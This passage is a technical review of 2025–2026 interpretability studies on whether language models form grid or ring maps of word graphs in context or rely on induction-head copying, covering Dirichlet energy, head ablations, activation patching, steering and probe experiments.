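where hᵢ is the averaged activation of word i and the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours. (The team's own formula counts each pair twice, which only doubles the result.) Take three words in a row, apple – bird – car, and suppose that each activation is a single number. If apple is 0, bird is 4 and car is 1, the energy is 4² + 3² = 25. If they are 0, 2 and 4, it is 2² + 2² = 8.

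Giving all three words the same number would reduce the energy to zero without representing the layout, and shrinking all the numbers would also reduce it. Researchers therefore often divide the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, including those that aren't neighbours. The first arrangement then scores 25/26 = 0.96 and the second 8/24 = 0.33. Three equally distant words would score 0.67, because two of the three pairs are neighbours.

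### How the layout appears

As the text grew longer, the 16 words moved into a grid-like arrangement. Rings and hexagonal grids appeared in the same way. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as expected for two fruits, but almost opposite each other by layer 26 of 32, as the ring required. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first works out the structure and then uses it to predict.

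They did consider a simpler explanation. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever the current word has already appeared in the text. With n words drawn at random, the chance of this after l words is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ.

For a ring of 50 words, that gives 64% after 50 words and 87% after 100. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, matching neither this curve nor the one for words that had appeared twice. This rules out perfect recall after a word has appeared once or twice, but not copying that becomes reliable only after many repetitions.

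The days of the week were a harder test, because language models already arrange them in a circle. The team put the seven days on a ring in a random order and gave the model pairs of new neighbours. The model's predictions followed the ordinary week at first, soon stopped doing so, and followed the new ring after enough examples. Even then, the old circle was still the largest pattern in the activations, appearing in the first two principal components, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. A pattern's prominence in such a plot is therefore a poor guide to how much the model relies on it.

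In a preliminary causal intervention, Park's team replaced the coordinates of the last word's activation on the first two components with those of another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised the figure to 68%. The components clearly affect the predictions, but each word has its own position on them, so its coordinates also help to identify it. If the change makes the model process "apple" as "car", it will predict whatever usually follows "car", whether or not it has a map of the grid.

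### Copying as an explanation

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argued that a known copying mechanism accounts for both the accuracy and the drawing. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, had described attention heads that follow a simple rule: if B came after A earlier in the text, predict B when A occurs again. Two kinds of head cooperate to do this, and together they form an induction circuit:

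1. When the text contains "apple bird", a previous-token head adds information about "apple" to the activation at "bird".
2. When "apple" occurs again, an induction head searches for earlier positions that carry information about "apple", and finds "bird".
3. The induction head raises the probability of "bird".

In a walk over a grid, consecutive words are always neighbours, so every word the circuit copies is a valid answer. If "apple" has been followed by "bird" and "house", the circuit can divide the probability between them. The heads in this circuit also matter in ordinary tasks. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removed such heads from models with about three billion parameters and found that the models learned less from worked examples, especially models whose design repeats or duplicates layers.

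To find induction heads and previous-token heads in Llama, Arditi gave the model a sequence of 32 random tokens twice in a row. During the repetition, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's first appearance, 31 places back. A previous-token head always attends one place back. He ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed these two patterns, set the output of the highest-ranking ones to zero, and measured accuracy on walks of 1,400 words.

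| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Both kinds of head are important for the task, but removing them affected the drawing differently. Without the top 32 induction heads, accuracy fell to 0.40 but the grid was still visible, so a clear map in the activations is not enough for good predictions. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads made the grid disappear, and accuracy stopped improving as the text got longer. This second result is harder to interpret, because previous-token heads also supply the information that induction heads rely on, so removing them would harm copying even if the map played no part.

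### How averaging draws a grid

Arditi also explained why previous-token heads would produce a map that nobody needs. They mix some of the previous word into the current one, and in a walk the previous word is always a neighbour. Averaging over many occurrences of "apple" then gives a mixture of "apple" and all its neighbours. He imitated this by giving each of the 16 words a random vector **e** of 4,096 numbers and replacing it with

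**e**ᵢ + (average of **e**ⱼ over the neighbours j of i).

Before this step, principal component analysis showed a shapeless cloud. After it, the same analysis showed a clear grid.

The row of three words shows why. Let their original vectors **a**, **b** and **c** have length 1 and be at right angles to one another, as random vectors with many dimensions nearly are. Mixing turns apple into **a** + **b**, bird into **b** + (**a** + **c**)/2, and car into **c** + **b**. Bird is now halfway between the other two, so all three lie on a straight line in the right order. Their normalised energy has dropped from 0.67 to 0.33 without any search for that layout.

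On a ring, one can calculate which patterns the mixing strengthens. A pattern that rises and falls k times on the way round a ring of n words is multiplied by

1 + cos(2πk/n).

With ten words, mixing multiplies a pattern that rises and falls once by 1.81, one that rises and falls twice by 1.31, and one that alternates from word to word by 0. Random vectors contain all these patterns in about equal amounts, so after mixing the slowest patterns are the strongest, and they place the words on a circle.

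This weakens another of the original arguments. Park and colleagues had proved that, among activations with a certain spread, those with the lowest energy would have particular principal components. The components they measured on the grid had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to these, which they took as support for the idea that the model performs a kind of optimisation. But averaging neighbours favours much the same slow patterns, so the match does not distinguish the two explanations.

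Single activations supported the averaging account too. Where "math" followed "plane", its activation tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

Arditi concedes that his model is much simpler than a real network. An attention head passes on only part of the previous word's activation, in altered form, and Llama has many heads and layers. His experiments also cover only one grid task, which copying alone can solve. The most awkward problem is that previous-token heads work from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many words.

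He cites *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) for this. The paper analyses a simplified transformer in which each word attends to a fixed set of other words, in proportion to how often these have occurred. It proves that the activation at position k differs from a stable value for its word by at most γ/√k, where γ is a constant, so a text 25 times as long makes this limit a fifth as large. Each layer averages the stable values again, which strengthens the slow patterns further. If every layer mixed as in the ring example, five layers would make the slowest pattern about five times as strong as the one that rises and falls twice.

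The theory also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero. Its assumption about attention matched more than 70% of the attention connections that Yang and colleagues measured in real models. They do not try to explain why attention takes this form. Their result makes averaging a more plausible source of the map, but does not show whether the model uses the map.

### Tasks that copying cannot solve

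A model that has recovered the layout should be able to use it for something other than predicting the next step of the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The words were arranged in grids or lines of 16 or 25 places. Lepori and colleagues call information inert if researchers can read it from the activations but it plays no causal role in the model's response.

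The first test only delayed the prediction. In one version, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model continued it directly. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to begin a reply before giving the next word. The models usually gave a valid word in the first version but struggled in the second, even with longer walks. Yet the activations reflected the layout equally well in both versions.

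Induction circuits could plausibly explain this. When the walk breaks off at "apple" and the model continues it immediately, an induction head can retrieve a word that followed "apple" earlier. At the start of a reply, the current token is a formatting marker or an answer label, so the same lookup gives no useful word. The map is still in the activations for the walk, but the models apparently cannot use it when starting a reply.

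In the second test, the prompt gave examples of a new rule after the walk, pairing each word with the one two squares below it. The model had to apply the rule to another word. Other versions used one step, or two steps down and one across. The best results on the 4 × 4 grid were about 40% for both the one-step and two-step rules.

Even this figure overstates what the models had learned. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour from the walk would be right 33% of the time. For the two-step rule, the prompt contained six examples. If these were all different, they used 12 of the 16 words. Excluding the word in the question, that left three words, one of which was the answer, so a model that only avoided words in the examples would also score 33%.

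The researchers then added each word's coordinates to the prompt. Some models now scored above 75% on the 4 × 4 grid, so difficulty with the rule does not explain their earlier failure. The activations for words in the examples also reflected the layout less well than those for the same words in the walk. The models apparently had not carried the layout over from the walk to the examples, where they needed it. By the standard of unpractised tasks, this representation is not faithful, even if a plot of the activations clearly shows the grid.

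Lepori and colleagues tested models that reason in writing, giving GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models walks of 1,500 words, or 1,500 pairs of neighbours from a line. These models did better on lines, some of them fairly well, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt included the layout. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often mentioned a grid of the right size, which was all the lenient scoring required.

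The models scored higher, but not perfectly, when they were told the size of the grid and that the examples linked one position to another. Restricting the written reasoning usually hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro but in many cases helped the smaller Flash. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones might write a short program to reconstruct the grid.

### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry*, also tested Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts that mixed two layouts. They built the prompts from 100-word stretches, each generated by a walk over either a 4 × 4 grid or a ring of 16 words, and varied the share of each layout. They argue that copying alone cannot explain the results, and that the model also infers which structure generated the text.

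Part of their case is that the model learned the ring from less text than the grid. Listing the ring's 16 links takes 64 bits and listing the grid's 24 links takes 96, so the model may favour simpler structures. But copying could produce the same difference. Counting both directions, the ring has 32 transitions between words and the grid has 48. In texts of equal length, each ring transition therefore occurs one and a half times as often as each grid transition, which gives a copying mechanism more examples to copy.

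Their argument from the activations is stronger. When the grid and the ring used the same 16 words and each supplied half of the text, both layouts appeared in the activations, in separate, orthogonal components. The researchers expected copying to produce a single blend of the two.

Yet averaging can also separate two structures, as an example with four words demonstrates. Suppose one graph links A with B and C with D, the other links A with C and B with D, and each supplies half of the text. If the words start as unrelated vectors **a**, **b**, **c** and **d** of equal length, mixing in the neighbours gives

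| Word | Vector after mixing |
|---|---|
| A | **a** + (**b** + **c**)/2 |
| B | **b** + (**a** + **d**)/2 |
| C | **c** + (**a** + **d**)/2 |
| D | **d** + (**b** + **c**)/2 |

The pair A and B now differs from the pair C and D along the direction **a** + **b** − **c** − **d**. The pair A and C differs from the pair B and D along **a** − **b** + **c** − **d**. These directions are at right angles, and the four vectors do not differ in any other direction. One component therefore represents the first graph and the other the second, although the process only involved averaging. A grid and a ring of 16 words are less symmetrical and may not separate as cleanly. Running Arditi's random-vector test on the mixed walks would show whether they do.

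The reported energy also fits the paper's account poorly. If the model gradually works out the layout, neighbouring words should become more similar and the normalised energy should fall. Instead, it rose from 0.785 in short texts to 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 words. The rise is smaller than the stated uncertainty and may be noise, but there is no sign of the expected fall. Unrelated vectors would score about 1.07 on this version of the measure, so the activations seem to have reflected some of the layout at both lengths.

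### Replacing and steering activations

Kowalyshyn and colleagues then intervened in the model in two ways. The first was activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They paired a prompt from the grid with a prompt from the ring that ended in the same word. While the model processed the ring prompt, they replaced the activation at the last word with the one from the grid prompt, and calculated

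(preference after patching − preference for ring prompt) / (preference for grid prompt − preference for ring prompt).

The preference for grid neighbours is the average score of the word's grid neighbours minus that of its ring neighbours. An effect of 0 means patching did not change this preference, and 1 means the preference became as strong as it was after the grid prompt. The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

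The last figure is almost inevitable because, near the end of the network, the activation at the last word already contains most of the model's prediction. Replacing that activation therefore replaces the prediction, however the model arrived at it. An induction circuit that had copied the right neighbour in an earlier layer would pass the same test.

To rule out copying, the team looked separately at grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the last word in the ring prompt. Patching at layers 26 and 30 favoured these too. But the activation came from the grid prompt, where a walk of 1,400 words crosses each of the 24 links about 58 times on average, so the model had many chances to copy those neighbours there. The test shows that the answer can move from one prompt to the other with the activation. It does not show that the model inferred a link it had never seen.

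The second intervention was steering, which adds the same vector to the activations in many prompts. The team subtracted the average activation after ring prompts from the average after grid prompts, multiplied the difference by five and added the result while the model processed new ring prompts. This produced 45% of the full change in preference. A random vector of the same length produced 2%, and a vector calculated after shuffling the grid and ring labels had almost no effect. Subtracting the original vector moved the preference in the opposite direction.

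So the activations contain some general information about which graph is in use, and this information affects the predictions. It need not be a map of the graph. Words in the middle of the grid have four neighbours and those in the corners have two, so a walk visits the middle more often, and middle words are more often the right answer. On the ring, all words are equally common. A vector that only made the middle words more likely would therefore push the model's preference towards the grid. The steering vector was also much less successful with specific links that were missing from the prompt. The paper concludes that copying and inference about structure work side by side, but none of its tests isolates the inference.

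### Transitions missing from the whole prompt

A better test of inference leaves a transition out of everything the model reads. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to Gemma 2 27B. Each of the 16 places on a hidden grid stood for four words of similar meaning, such as four animals or four foods. Whenever the walk reached a place, the program wrote one of its words at random. Certain pairs of words from neighbouring places never appeared next to each other.

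After long texts, the model still gave neighbouring words higher scores than words further away, even when the transitions to those neighbours were missing from the text. The advantage was somewhat smaller than for transitions it had seen. Literal copying cannot produce this result, since there was no earlier occurrence to copy.

A looser kind of copying, however, could predict word pairs that never appear in the prompt. Suppose "rain" and "snow" belong to one place, "dog" and "cat" to the next, and the text contains every combination except "rain dog". It still contains "snow dog" and "rain cat", and the model learned in training that rain resembles snow and dogs resemble cats. An induction head that also responds to similar words would predict "dog" after "rain" without any map of the 16 places. Giving each place four unrelated words would remove this shortcut. Hosseini and colleagues also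 did not change any activations, so their evidence concerns what the model predicts, not how it does so.

### Removing the map

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism* (Ransome, 2026) tested more directly whether Llama needs the map. After reproducing the original drawings, Ransome combined the main components from ten runs that had the same words in the same places. Three directions accounted for 93.3% of the variation among these components. Removing them from the activations lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions gave an accuracy of 89.7%.

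Without the top 32 previous-token heads, accuracy was 28%. Removing the three directions as well reduced it to 20%, barely above the 18.8% expected from guessing. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how these heads contribute, not just a by-product.

Another possible reading is the averaging account, in which the map consists of information about neighbouring words that previous-token heads have mixed in. Induction heads use this information to find an earlier "apple", so deleting the directions that carry it would make copying less accurate even if the model never used them as positions on a grid. In support of this account, Ransome found that the directions changed almost completely when he rearranged the same words on the grid, as expected if each word's activation depends on its neighbours.

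Supporters of the copying explanation showed that induction circuits are responsible for most of the model's next-word prediction, and that averaging is enough to produce the layout. Their opponents showed that the directions in which the layout appears affect the predictions. Both findings can be true, because copying can produce the layout and also depend on it. Studying next-word prediction can't do much more to settle the question, since a model can predict equally well with or without a map.

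### Worked examples from other grids

The most recent reply, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, including Park, 2026), therefore uses a task that requires two steps. It starts from the failures that Lepori's team found. The researchers put up to 32 complete demonstrations in the prompt before the actual question. Each had its own walk of 48 to 80 words, examples of moving two squares to the right, and a solved question. The grid kept the same shape, but the words were in new places every time, so the model could not copy an answer from one demonstration to the next.

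Accuracy rose on all nine models tested, which came from seven families. Lepori and colleagues had tried three demonstrations that kept every word in the same place, without success.

The researchers checked whether the demonstrations gave the models a better map. They trained a probe that reduces each word's activation to a point **z** with two coordinates on an ordinary grid, and estimates the probability that words u and v are neighbours as

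σ(β − ‖**z**ᵤ − **z**ᵥ‖²), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If β is 4, two words at a distance of 1 get a probability of 95%, and two at a distance of 3 get less than 1%. The probe identified neighbours equally well with and without demonstrations, and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed either. The map was already present without demonstrations, so the predictions did not improve because the map did.

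Demonstrations did change which directions in the activations represented the layout, so a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. The activations of words in the rule examples, which had reflected the layout poorly in Lepori's experiments, also reflected it better with demonstrations.

To test whether the models used the map, the team removed the directions that the probe had found, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this 20 times because later layers can restore deleted information from other directions. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. The loss from removing the map, minus the loss from removing random directions, was greater with demonstrations than without.

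This is the best evidence so far that a language model can use such a map on a task that literal copying cannot solve, but it is indirect. Random directions are a weak comparison because the map directions may also help identify the words, as in Park's original intervention. The demonstrations also made the models attend more to the walk and less to the rule examples, so losing any useful information from the walk would have hurt performance more.

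Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy rose only partly because the models used the map more, and that the models also learned shortcuts such as ruling out words already used. Demonstrations on a grid of a different shape also helped. The models may have learned to consult layouts in general, but the improvement could also come from ruling out used words, which works on a grid of any shape.
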